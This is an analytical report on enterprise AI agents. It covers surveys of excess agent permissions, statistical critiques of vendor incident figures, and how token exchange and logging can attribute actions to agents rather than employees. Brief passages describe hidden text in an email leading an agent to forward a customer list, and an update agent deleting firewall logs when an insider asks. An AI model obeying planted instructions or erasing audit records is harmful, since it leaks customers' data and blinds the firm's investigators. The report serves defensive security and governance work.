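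EMA's survey seems to point the other way. According to SecureWorld, 48.5% of respondents were very confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed and 45.5% were somewhat confident, or 94% in total. Yet only 32.7% said their agents received least-privilege access scoped to the task. The other answers were:

- broad standing access with periodic reviews (38.1%)
- broad access with few or no reviews (7.9%)
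- the full permissions of whoever deployed the agent (nearly 11%)
- no consistent process (almost 9%)

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the remaining two-thirds as running on broad standing permissions, but only 46% of respondents chose the two answers that fit this description. The headline of Alger (2026), *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, presents a share of organisations as a share of agents. The true share of agents would be below or above 33% depending on whether the companies that enforce least privilege run fewer or more agents than the others.

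At least 61% of respondents were confident even though their organisation did not use least privilege. They may have answered honestly, since somebody who has given an agent broad access may believe that its work requires all of it. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, told SecureWorld that such confidence usually reflects compliance, where a policy exists, people follow the procedure, and everyone assumes that the result is secure. Cequence sells technical controls and so benefits from this explanation, but it is plausible, especially for the 45.5% who were only somewhat confident.

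The EMA and Baron surveys can also both be right. EMA asked leaders about their own agents, and a person can easily think that companies often grant too much access but that their own company does not. Some of EMA's respondents may have been judging their own decisions, since the sample included chief information and technology officers, who approve agent deployments at 54.5% of the organisations.

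Part of the difference in confidence comes from the answer scales. Baron's 57% excludes the 19% who were "slightly" confident. Including them gives 76%, a fairer comparison with EMA's "at least somewhat confident". The remaining gap of 18 points is large, and EMA's respondents were almost three times as likely to be "very" confident.

In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), about 80% of the security chiefs who were fully confident they knew where their agents were were also highly concerned about excessive access. A vendor could therefore truthfully report the same group as either confident or worried.

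### Measurements from system records

A few companies have examined agents' permissions directly instead of asking about them in surveys. The most relevant figures come from Opsin Labs, which analysed companies' production environments between March 2025 and June 2026. Among agents with access beyond the default settings, 60% had "allow-all" access rather than permissions limited to their tasks. Opsin also judged that 60% of agents had capabilities beyond their original stated purpose.

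These figures are measurements of agents, but they depend on choices. The first leaves out agents that stayed on default settings, so the share among all agents is lower unless the defaults are equally broad. The second depends on how specifically people describe an agent's purpose, since almost any capability would fit "helps the sales team" but very few would fit "emails customers whose contracts end next month".

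Agent counts also depend on what counts as an agent. Sutherland (2026), in *AI Tools Are Provided Full Enterprise Access*, reports that Opsin found an average of one agent per employee, including drafts. A draft may never run, however broad its access. Nudge Security, which also works from its customers' records, found far fewer agents. In its November 2026 report, according to Markovic, the median organisation with any agents had seven. A few companies with thousands of agents would raise an average more than a median, but the two firms are probably also counting different things.

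Nudge Security's report is based on telemetry (records that software collects automatically) from its customers' systems. Telemetry can show which AI tools are present and what they connect to, without relying on a manager's memory. Nudge Security found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organisations and at least one OpenAI integration in 67%. Markovic writes that agents "often" run on employees' credentials, but gives no percentage and doesn't compare the permissions granted with those used. The report is good evidence that agents run on employees' credentials, but not of how much of that access they need.

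Using telemetry from cloud systems, the security vendor Tenable (2026) found that 18% of organisations had at least one overprivileged role that AI services on Amazon's cloud could assume. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on while it works. These roles could give an agent excess access, but the finding does not show that any agent used it.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, produced with Cyera, compares the permissions granted to human workers with those they used. It covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, 96% of the permissions went unused. Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, argues that agents will inherit this unused access.

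The 96% figure exaggerates what a typical agent would inherit. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days, so many of the unused permissions belong to accounts their owners didn't use in that time. A salesperson who sets up a sales agent presumably uses the customer database, so the figure for active users is more relevant. Active users left 83% of their permissions unused, which is still a lot of access for an agent to inherit.

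Some permissions are necessary even though they are rarely used. An accountant who closes the books once a year needs permissions that would go unused in most 90-day periods. On the other hand, Oso counts a permission as fully used if a worker exercises it once, even if the worker could read a thousand documents and read only one. Workers opened only 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. Oso also notes that its data come from companies that already invest in controlling access. Other companies might well have more unused permissions.

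In Salesforce, a widely used customer database, the permissions "View All Data" and "Modify All Data" override the normal limits on which records a user can see or change. Cyera's analysis of Salesforce found that most organisations gave administrative access to about 5% of users, but several gave it to nearly 30%. In an organisation with the higher figure, an employee building a sales agent would have a fair chance of giving it control of the entire database.

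| Source | Based on | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | Answers | Agree that agents often get more access than necessary | 74% of respondents |
| EMA for Cequence | Answers | Give agents least-privilege access | 32.7% of organisations |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Answers | Agents can write to email | 40% of organisations |
| Opsin Labs | Records | "Allow-all" access, among agents beyond default settings | 60% of agents |
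| Tenable | Records | Overprivileged role that an AI service could assume | 18% of organisations |
| Oso | Records | Permissions left unused by active human users | 83% of permissions |

### Shared credentials and incidents

If excess access is dangerous, organisations that grant more of it should have more incidents. VentureBeat's June survey allows a related comparison between organisations whose agents share credentials and those where every agent has its own scoped identity. Sharing credentials is only a rough proxy for excess access, because a shared key can have few permissions and an agent's own account can have more than it needs.

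Of the 107 organisations, 74 had some credential sharing, and 47 of these reported an incident or near-miss in the past twelve months. Another 22 gave every agent its own identity, and 9 of these reported one. The remaining 11 fitted neither group. The gap between the two rates is

47/74 − 9/22 = 63.5% − 40.9% = 22.6 percentage points

Two groups this small could differ by a fair amount through chance alone. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary from one random sample to another:

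√(0.635 × 0.365 / 74 + 0.409 × 0.591 / 22) = 0.119, or 11.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap:

22.6 ± 1.96 × 11.9 = −0.7 to 45.9 points

The data are therefore compatible with anything from no difference to a difference of about 46 points. VentureBeat acknowledges that the fully scoped group is small and that the result does not prove causation, but still concludes that the gap "suggests significance". That conclusion is too strong, because a difference is conventionally called statistically significant when the 95% interval excludes zero, and this interval narrowly includes zero.

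The result is very close to the threshold for significance. If 8 of the 22 organisations had reported an incident or near-miss instead of 9, the interval would have run from about 4 to 50 points, and the gap would have counted as significant. If 11 had reported one, the gap would have shrunk to 13.5 points. A difference of one or two answers is not a good reason to change one's mind about shared credentials. The calculation also assumes random samples, but VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, so the real uncertainty is larger.

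Another problem is that some organisations in VentureBeat's groups appear to have given contradictory answers. Respondents could choose more than one description of their agents, and 34 organisations (32%) said every agent had its own scoped identity. VentureBeat put only 22 of these in the fully scoped group. It counted the other 12 as sharing, apparently because they had also ticked an answer about sharing.

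Moving these 12 organisations to the scoped group could change the result considerably. If 8 of them had an incident or near-miss, roughly the rate among all the sharing organisations, the totals would be 39 of 62 sharing organisations and 17 of 34 scoped ones, a gap of 13 points. If all 12 had one, the scoped group would have the higher rate. If only 5 did, the gap would widen to about 27 points. Counting the 12 as sharing is reasonable, but the finding depends on that choice.

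A later article, VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, reports credential sharing in nearly two-thirds of agent fleets. If the incident comparison were repeated on the same number of new respondents and showed the same rates, combining the two samples would narrow the interval to roughly 6 to 39 points.

### Teleport's larger gap

Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to computing infrastructure, found a much larger difference in *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). In the survey, 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems had AI-related incidents, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege access. Teleport hired Eleven Market Research, which held telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees.

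The survey of US respondents covered more than agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, the survey's definition of "AI in infrastructure" included communication between machines, compliance automation and incident detection. A tool that sorts security alerts would count even if it could not change anything.

Teleport's interviewers asked how an AI system's privileges compared with those of a human doing the same task. 51% said the AI had slightly more access and 19% said significantly more. Teleport then describes the results as two groups, one with more access than needed and one with appropriate access, but a comparison with humans doesn't show how much access the AI needs. An AI system that checks every server for faults may need wider access than an engineer who looks after ten of them. A system with the same access as an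 employee may have far too much, as Oso's figures on unused permissions suggest.

Teleport does not publish the size of the two groups, though its other figures allow a good guess. If the over-privileged group is the 70% who said AI had more access, the overall incident rate should be

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% = 58%

The published overall rate is 59%, made up of 35% with confirmed incidents and 24% with suspected ones. The close match suggests that Teleport divided the sample this way, and that both the 76% and the 17% include suspected incidents. The groups would then contain about 144 and 61 organisations, and the 95% interval for the gap between their rates would run from about 47 to 71 points, which is too large a difference for chance to explain.

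Teleport (2026) announced in a press release that companies with excessive AI permissions experienced "4.5x more security incidents". The ratio of 76% to 17% is about 4.5, but these percentages are shares of organisations with at least one confirmed or suspected incident, not counts of incidents.

### What else could produce the gaps

Teleport's chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, takes the result as proof that the danger comes from access and not from AI itself. But organisations that use AI heavily may both grant broader access and have more incidents, which could account for some of the gap between 76% and 17%. In the same survey, 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident, compared with 33% of the others. Teleport leaves the cause open, but a likely explanation is that confident organisations use AI more, which gives them more opportunities for something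 to go wrong. Teleport offers much the same explanation for the high incident rate in financial services (84%), which it thinks is further ahead in adopting AI.

AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) describes a similar "paradox", in which between 62% and 72% of confident respondents reported unauthorised access involving AI. These figures do not show a paradox without the rate among respondents who lacked confidence, which might have been the same.

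Company size could explain some of the gap in VentureBeat's survey between companies whose agents share credentials and those whose agents don't, because incidents and near-misses were more common at larger companies. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since VentureBeat found the gap concentrated among companies with 101 to 1,000 employees. The number of agents is harder to rule out. A company counted as sharing credentials if any of its agents did, and each agent it adds makes both sharing and an incident more likely.

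An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of all companies run three agents and half run thirty. Each agent has a 10% chance of using a shared credential and, independently, a 5% chance of being involved in an incident or near-miss during the year. Among companies with any sharing, 64% would then have an incident or near-miss, compared with 18% of companies with none. Sharing does no harm in this example. The 46-point gap arises because companies with thirty agents are more likely to have both a shared credential and an incident or near-miss.

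Better detection could skew the results in either direction. A company that reviews its agents' access is more likely both to find that the access is excessive and to notice an incident, which would widen the gap Teleport reported. But separate identities make it easier to see what each agent did, so the 22 fully scoped organisations in VentureBeat's survey may have caught a larger share of their near-misses. In that case, the true difference is larger than 22.6 points.

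Hindsight is also a problem, because both surveys asked about past incidents and access at the same time. After an agent deletes forty customer records, for example, the firm may check the agent's permissions and find that it never needed the right to delete. A firm without an incident may not know that its agent has the same excess access, because it has had no reason to check. Incidents can also have the opposite effect on the results, because some companies will have responded to one by giving every agent its own identity. Those companies would then be in the scoped group with an incident on their record.

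One person also answered both questions for each organisation, and an incident can affect that person's other answers. In VentureBeat's June survey, a third of respondents whose organisations had had an incident or near-miss thought that attackers using AI were ahead of their defences, compared with 8% of those with neither. Incidents do not make respondents gloomier about everything, though, as those who had had one rated their security tools higher in the August follow-up.

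None of this makes broad access harmless. If an agent's account does not allow it to delete customers, it cannot do so whatever its instructions, and neither can a thief with its key. But restricting access often makes an incident less serious without preventing it. If the office-equipment firm restricts its sales agent to a few fields and the agent emails one customer's contract date to another, the firm still has an incident to report. A survey that records only whether an incident occurred would not show the benefit, even if the restriction had protected the rest of the database.

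A better test would record each agent's permissions at the start of a year, so that hindsight could not affect the record, then count the incidents involving that agent and the damage they caused. Comparing agents that do similar work within one company would remove most of the differences in company size and in how well companies detect incidents.

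## Why agent and human actions look alike in the records

A firm can count the incidents involving a particular agent only if its records show which actions that agent took. Often they don't, because of how business software identifies its users.

### From sign-in to log line

At the office-equipment firm, a salesperson named Jo Brook signs in at nine with a password and a code from a phone. The firm's identity provider checks both and issues a token. The token contains Brook's account name, the name of the system that will accept it, and an expiry time. It also has a digital signature, which makes any alteration detectable. Brook's browser sends the token with every request to the customer database, so Brook doesn't have to type the password again.

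When Brook sets up the sales agent and clicks "allow" to let it use the customer database, the identity provider issues another token with Brook's name in it, this time to the agent's software. At 14:02 the AI model requests the record of customer 4471, and the software sends the request with the token. The database checks that the token's signature is genuine and that the token is still valid and permits reading customer records. It then returns the record and logs the request under the name in the token, which is Brook's.

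The database never checks whether a person or a program sent the request. Most tokens used for such requests are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that these tokens do not prove identity.

Like an AI agent, an ordinary email program acts under its user's name, but it sends a message only after the user presses a button. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, treats such clicks as a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent acts without these clicks, on the basis of a sentence or perhaps a scanned invoice. In one of the paper's examples, a single instruction to reallocate an advertising budget leads to hundreds of requests within seconds. Systems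 often log each request exactly as they would log the employee's own actions.

### Four log lines for the same request

An agent can act under any of the four kinds of identity listed in Baron's survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) calls the resulting mix an "identity gray area", in which organisations treat agents neither fully as users nor as programs with their own identities. The table shows what the customer database would log for the same request under each arrangement.

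| Arrangement | Log line |
|---|---|
| The person's own identity | 14:02, j.brook, read, customer 4471 |
| Shared service account | 14:02, svc-customers, read, customer 4471 |
| Workload identity for the application | 14:02, sales-assistant, read, customer 4471 |
| Dedicated agent identity | 14:02, renewals-agent-07, read, customer 4471 |

If the agent uses Brook's own identity, the log line is the same as if Brook had opened the record by hand. Use of the shared service account suggests that software made the request, but the invoicing system and the website use that account too, and so could any engineer with the key.

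A workload identity is better evidence of which program acted. South describes SPIFFE, a standard under which a company's infrastructure automatically gives each running program a short-lived identity document that other systems can verify. Nobody has to copy a key into a settings file, where another program or person might find it. However, the sales assistant application might run the renewals agent, a complaints agent and an ordinary script that prepares a nightly report, and all three would appear in the log as "sales-assistant".

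Giving every agent its own identity removes this ambiguity. If ten salespeople each run a copy of the renewals agent under one name, the log shows that a renewals agent acted, but not which copy. South argues that identifying an agent means knowing which instance acted and the properties of the system behind it, such as the model and version. The version could matter a lot if an agent began sending odd emails the day after a supplier replaced the model.

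### What an investigator needs to know

Suppose a firm's customer list turns up at a competitor, and the log contains an export of the list at 14:02. An investigator would want to know whether a person or an agent exported it, if it was an agent, which one, who started the task, and who intended the export.

| Arrangement | Agent or person? | Which agent? | Who started the task? | Whose intention? |
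|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own identity | No answer | No answer | Usually the account's owner | No answer |
| Shared service account | Probably software | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Workload identity | Software, but perhaps not an agent | Only if the application runs just one | No answer | No answer |
| Dedicated agent identity | Agent | Yes | No answer | No answer |

When the agent acts under its own identity instead of Brook's, investigators can answer two more questions from the log but lose the answer to another, because Brook's name no longer appears. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an example in which a malicious employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete files, so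 it does both. If the surviving records name only the update agent, the investigator can tell that it deleted the logs but not who asked it to.

Even when an agent runs under Brook's own identity, the log can name the wrong person. If Brook builds the agent and shares it with the sales team, the log may show Brook's name for every task a colleague starts.

Security specialists use "non-repudiation" to mean evidence strong enough that people cannot credibly deny what they did. NIST warns in its post that agents running under employees' accounts undermine it. If a customer list is leaked from such an account, an employee who stole it can blame the agent, and an employee whose agent leaked it has no way to prove that.

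*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February 2026, divides the problem similarly. It proposes work on distinguishing agents from people, linking each action to the agent that took it, linking agents to the users they act for, and tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. An investigator would need a record of where the prompts and data came from to work out whose intention an action carried out, and none of the four log lines contains it.

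### Impersonation and delegation

A log can identify both the agent and the person if the token identifies both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an extension of the OAuth standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person. In impersonation, the program receives some or all of the person's rights, and any system that receives the token treats the program as that person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and acts as the person's representative.

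An agent can impersonate a person even with narrow access. For example, it could impersonate Brook with a token that only lets it read customer names and expires after a minute. Restricting the agent's permissions therefore does not make its actions easier to attribute. That takes a separate change, such as naming the agent in the token, which leaves its permissions the same.

To obtain a token, the agent's software sends a request to an authorisation server, the part of the identity provider that issues tokens. It must enclose a subject token, which represents Brook, and can also enclose an actor token, which represents the agent. If it sends only the subject token, the result can only be impersonation. If it sends both, the server can issue a token with contents like these:

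```
{
  "iss": "https://login.office-firm.example",
  "aud": "https://customers.office-firm.example",
  "exp": 1796134020,
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "sub": "j.brook",
  "act": { "sub": "renewals-agent-07" }
}
```

The first two entries name the issuer and the system that should accept the token. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 14:07 on 1 December 2026. The scope allows the agent to read customer records but not to change them. The "sub" (subject) entry names Brook, and the "act" (actor) entry names the agent acting for Brook. Without the "act" entry, this would be an impersonation token, and it would give the database no indication that an agent was involved.

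If the database copies both names into its log, the line might read "14:02, renewals-agent-07 for j.brook, read, customer 4471". From this, an investigator can see that an agent acted, which one it was, and on whose authority.

The standard also covers chains of agents. If the renewals agent asks a writing agent to draft emails, the next token can name the writing agent under "act", with the renewals agent in another "act" entry inside it. The most recent agent is outermost and the earliest is innermost. The earlier agents are listed only for information, and the database must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. Their names are useful to an investigator, but the database will work properly even if it never logs them.

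### How the agent's name gets lost

A company can adopt token exchange and still end up with impersonation. Jones and colleagues let the authorisation server and its settings determine whether a token names both parties. An administrator who wants to get the sales agent running may never check that setting.

The receiving application can also discard the agent's name. A customer database that predates agents might check the scope and expiry time, then log only the "sub" entry. The agent would work without triggering an error message, so the firm might not notice the missing name until an investigation.

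McGuinness, in *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, complains that the software industry treats information about the actor as optional. Some systems infer delegation from the context or from the identifier of the program that requested the token, instead of reading an "act" entry. This may be enough within one product, but it fails when products from different companies have to read each other's tokens.

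Services between the agent and the database can also obscure which agent acted. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The agent sends its request to an MCP server, which passes it on to a system such as Salesforce. South noted in October 2025 that MCP did not yet fully standardise how the server should identify itself to that system, so companies often built their own solutions. If the server uses one key for all agents, Salesforce will log the same account for all of them.

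For older systems that cannot read the new tokens, South suggests a gateway that exchanges a detailed agent token for the simple key the older system accepts. The gateway can log the agent's name, but the older system still logs only the key's account. An investigator then has to match entries in the two logs. If several agents read customer records every second, matching by time alone will be unreliable, and both logs would need to include a shared request number.

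The same mistake can happen at more points in a long chain. If the writing agent's software later exchanges its token for a new one without including an actor token, the new token may name only Brook. Every system after that point would log Brook as the person reading the records.

### Cases that a second name does not settle

Some agents, such as browser agents, never use a token of their own. A browser agent looks at web pages and clicks and types as an employee would. If Brook signs in and tells the agent to correct twenty phone numbers, it works inside Brook's open session. The website receives the same kind of form submissions as it would from Brook, and there is no token exchange, so there is nowhere to add an "act" entry. According to South, it is then "nearly impossible" to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

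South considers Web Bot Auth a promising approach to this problem. Under this proposal, an agent's software attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that a website can recognise the platform behind the agent. This mainly helps public websites tell well-behaved agents from other bots. It does not link an action to the employee who asked for it, and an agent whose maker does not sign its requests remains hard to recognise. Inside a company, the employee's laptop may hold better evidence, provided the agent's software keeps a history of its clicks and the company collects it.

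The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that operators cannot always see the sub-agents an agent starts. Nested "act" entries would help by naming each agent, but those names may not explain an error. Suppose one agent retrieves an outdated discount, another adds it to the renewal plan, and a third emails it to the customer. Each agent acted reasonably on the information it received. The cause may be a design decision, such as leaving out a check on the discount's date, and no log of the agents' actions would contain that decision.

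An agent may also work for several people at once. In *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (Zorz, 2026), Michael Scott, the security chief of the data security vendor Immuta, describes agents that serve several employees with different permissions and may create another agent for part of a task. South found no popular protocol that supported agents shared by a group. If three salespeople direct one agent in a group chat, the "sub" entry can identify only one of them, even if the agent's action combined instructions from all three.

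In other cases, the records can be complete but responsibility is still disputed. The firm might require Brook to approve each email before the agent sends it. The log would then correctly show that Brook approved the message and the agent sent it. But NIST's post warns that frequent approval requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. It compares this to a known attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one.

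Better records can help a little. The firm could store the exact text that Brook saw and how long Brook took to click. Approving a long email after two seconds would suggest that Brook hadn't read it. The firm would still have to decide how much blame belongs to Brook and how much to the manager who expected two hundred emails a day.

Purchase records can also leave it unclear whether a person or an agent acted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, keeps one signed record of the user's general instruction and another of the approval for a specific purchase. The parties to a dispute could compare the two. But if the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent can generate the approval itself, so an approval does not always mean that a person looked at the purchase.

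Code that an agent writes is harder to trace when a developer commits it, which means adding it to the shared project under their own name. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change the firm's invoice page, skims the 300 lines it produces and commits them. Months later, a flaw in those lines exposes customers' invoices. The web server logs the exposure under the website's service account, and the code's history lists the developer. Nothing records the agent's role unless the developer or the coding tool added a note to the commit.

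Such notes would help the firm find other code from the same agent, which might contain the same flaw. They would not necessarily excuse the developer, because many firms hold whoever commits code responsible for it, even if a colleague or an agent wrote it.

Planted instructions are the hardest case. If hidden text in an email causes the renewals agent to forward the customer list, a perfect log line would name the agent, acting for Brook. Both names would be correct, but Brook never wanted the list sent. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for a clear distinction between human intent and agent execution. In this case, the log would also need to distinguish Brook's intent from that of the person who planted the text, who has no account at the firm.

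To do that, the firm has to keep the text that the AI model received before it acted, and note where each part came from. An investigator could then find the hidden instruction. To show that the instruction caused the action, the investigator could run the task again without the email and see whether the agent still forwards the list. The investigator would need to repeat this test several times because, according to the Australian guidance, agents may act differently even when the prompt appears identical. Contracts and the law would then determine whether Brook, the firm or the agent's supplier is responsible for the loss.

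### Remedies by late 2026

Most of the technical parts needed to tell agent actions from human ones already exist, but companies lack an agreed way to combine them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that developers give every agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. They also advise companies to keep a register of agents and deny access to any agent not on it. The partners are the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Their guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, does not specify a common format for logs.

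NIST is developing more detailed instructions through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection. The initial plan did not cover agents from untrusted outside sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

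The NCCoE project plans to publish a practice guide with example implementations. In late 2026 it was still collecting comments and had not published the guide. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has several relevant drafts. One of them, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing a protocol. Its six contributors come from companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, which means the group has agreed to work on the text but has not necessarily approved the result. By September,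 a working-group document had replaced the original draft.

Other drafts address particular gaps but had no such backing when they appeared, since anyone can submit a draft to the IETF:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to name the acting party in different types of token.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want audit records to connect the user's intent with the delegation, the authorisation and the resulting action.
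- Liu and Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents.

If companies adopted all three proposals, an investigator could follow a task from Brook's instruction to the last agent in the chain. The companies would first have to agree on how the proposals fit together, because they partly overlap.

Companies can already buy dedicated identities for agents. South names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta, which let administrators approve and audit agents much as they do employees. These products had limited ability to work together when South wrote. A firm that uses one provider for all its systems could therefore solve much of the problem now, but when a firm's agent acts in a supplier's system, the records there might still not identify the agent.

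Researchers have proposed more portable methods of delegation and identification. Some proposals that South reviews would give each agent instance a globally unique identifier and its own keys, so that it could prove its identity without a central provider. Others use tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, that an agent can narrow by itself before passing them to a sub-agent. A system at the end of the chain could check the restrictions without contacting the original issuer. The drawback is that if Brook withdraws the sales agent's access, there may be no immediate way to cancel the narrower tokens the agent has already passed on.

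### Cost, privacy and the monitoring of staff

Full records of what an agent read and did take up a lot of space. Suppose the sales agent makes 1,000 requests in an afternoon, and the model receives 40 kilobytes of text before each one. The complete inputs would take up 40 megabytes, while an ordinary 100-byte log line for each request would take up 100 kilobytes in total, or 400 times less. The Australian guidance describes full records as often repetitive and loosely structured, which also makes them hard to search.

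The firm could reduce the difference by saving only the text that changed between requests. It could also limit full records to riskier tasks, such as exports and payments. Adding the agent's name to each log line takes up almost no space, although changing an old application to add it may be expensive. Cost is a reasonable objection to storing every prompt, but a weaker one to recording which agent acted and for whom.

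Privacy is a more serious objection. South warns that identifiable agents make it possible to track their users across services and build detailed profiles of them. One answer is selective disclosure, which uses cryptography to prove a single fact, such as that an agent may read medical data, without revealing the agent's identity. Combining these techniques with existing identity standards remains difficult. Jones and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution: including as little data in a token as possible and, in some cases, representing the user by a pseudonym. The firm could keep the list that links pseudonyms to employees and consult it only during an investigation.

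The logs can themselves become a security risk. At a hospital, an agent's prompts may contain patients' histories, so a complete record of the prompts is another copy of sensitive data to protect. According to NIST's post, companies also often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs, where a thief could find and use them.

Detailed attribution also lets managers monitor employees more closely. A record of every instruction and approval would show how quickly Brook works, what Brook asks for help with and which messages Brook approved without reading. Detecting browser agents by their behaviour could require even closer monitoring, because the firm would have to study how employees type and move the mouse to recognise when an agent takes over. But Brook also benefits from better records, because without them Brook's name appears beside emails Brook never saw. The firm could provide much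 of that benefit by naming the agent in every log line and letting only investigators read the prompts.

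## How many organisations say they can tell agents from people

In CSA's survey for Aembit, 68% of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of people. This is the best-known figure on attribution, but other answers in the same survey, and other surveys, suggest that far fewer organisations have no way of telling them apart.

### What the 68% includes

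Baron reports that 32% of respondents could tell agent actions from human ones "very clearly". The 68% is everyone who chose another answer, including respondents who could tell the difference fairly clearly and any who were unsure. Leaving out the word "very" makes it seem that none of them could tell clearly.

Baron's text does not break down the 68%, but three other questions in the survey give an idea of how people use such scales. For each, the top answer included "very" and the next was slightly weaker.

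| Question | "Very" | Next answer down | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are you that agents have clear identities and suitable access? | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| How confident are you that you could quickly revoke an agent's access? | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| How consistently do you apply your access rules to agents? | 22% | 32% | 46% |

For the tasks in the table, between 41% and 49% of the respondents who did not choose the top answer chose the next one down. If the same was true for telling agents from people, roughly 28 to 34 of the 68 percentage points represent organisations that could do it fairly clearly. That would leave 34% to 40% with real difficulty or no idea. This is only an estimate by analogy, and respondents may find attribution harder than the tasks in the table. But the headline 68% could easily be almost twice the share of organisations that have a serious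 problem.

Other results would also look worse if treated the same way. CSA could have reported that 71% of organisations were not confident they could revoke an agent's access, even though nearly half of that group were moderately confident.

Later accounts moved further from the question. ITPro, whose headline said "workers" instead of organisations, wrote that 68% "can't accurately identify" agent activity. Accuracy differs from clarity, since an analyst might take an hour to work out who changed a record and still get the right answer. By November, Stojan was reporting that 68% could not reliably tell agent activity from human activity "in logs", though Baron's account of the question does not mention logs. Stojan took the figure from a CSA research note and warned that the note was AI-assisted, had no formal review and relied on vendor-sponsored surveys. Security Point Break's *AI Agent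 Overload* is one of the few accounts that kept the words "very clearly".

### Telling actions apart and tracing them back

The same respondents were more positive about tracing. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator (44% somewhat and 25% strongly), and 64% agreed that their policies explicitly differentiate between agents and human users (34% somewhat and 30% strongly). At least 37% of respondents said they could trace an agent's actions but could not very clearly distinguish them from a person's, assuming everyone answered both of those questions.

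These answers do not have to conflict, because telling agents from people is a different task from tracing an agent's action. An investigator who wants to tell them apart takes an action and works out whether an agent or a person performed it. Tracing starts with something an agent is known to have done and looks for what set it off. If the sales agent works under Jo Brook's login, the log may make the agent's actions easy to trace but impossible to tell from Jo Brook's own. If the agent has its own identity, its actions may be easy to identify but impossible to trace.

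The word "context" also makes the statement about tracing easy to agree with. A respondent could agree because the firm knows that an email came from the renewals process, even if it doesn't know which salesperson started it. A firm with a policy that every agent must use its own account can still have agents that use employees' accounts.

Organisations may also have little use for knowing who started a task. Asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, only 6% of Baron's respondents named the user who initiated it. The most common answers were security or IT teams (28%) and development or engineering teams (25%). A firm that always holds the engineering team responsible has less reason to record who typed the instruction.

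Much of the apparent contradiction, though, comes from how the report counts. The 68% who could not distinguish agents from people includes everyone who gave less than the top answer, while the 69% who could trace agents' actions includes both levels of agreement. The figures for the two abilities are similar when both are counted the same way. Counting only the top answers, 32% could distinguish agents from people, 25% could trace agents' actions and 30% had policies that separate the two. Counting the top two answers, 69% could trace agents' actions and, on the estimate above, 60% to 66% could distinguish them from people's.

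Respondents' plans fit this milder reading. When Baron asked about future identity and access challenges, 46% named distinguishing human from agent activity, fewer than the 59% who named preventing agents from having too much access. Asked which improvements would be most useful, 45% chose clearer separation of agent and human identities. But respondents chose about two answers to each question on average, so some may have been worried about attribution and still picked other answers.

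### Which identities agents use

The survey's figures on agents' identities are easier to interpret, because they concern particular arrangements. When an agent performs an action, the organisation represents it by:

- an application or workload identity (52%)
- a shared or generic service account (43%)
- a dedicated identity for the agent (36%)
- a human user's identity (31%)

A further 12% were unsure. If the unsure respondents ticked nothing else, the others ticked an average of 1.8 arrangements each. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* also notes that several approaches often coexist in one organisation. A company might identify every action of its coding agent but none of its sales agent's. Its security manager would then have to choose one answer about how clearly the company can tell agents from people.

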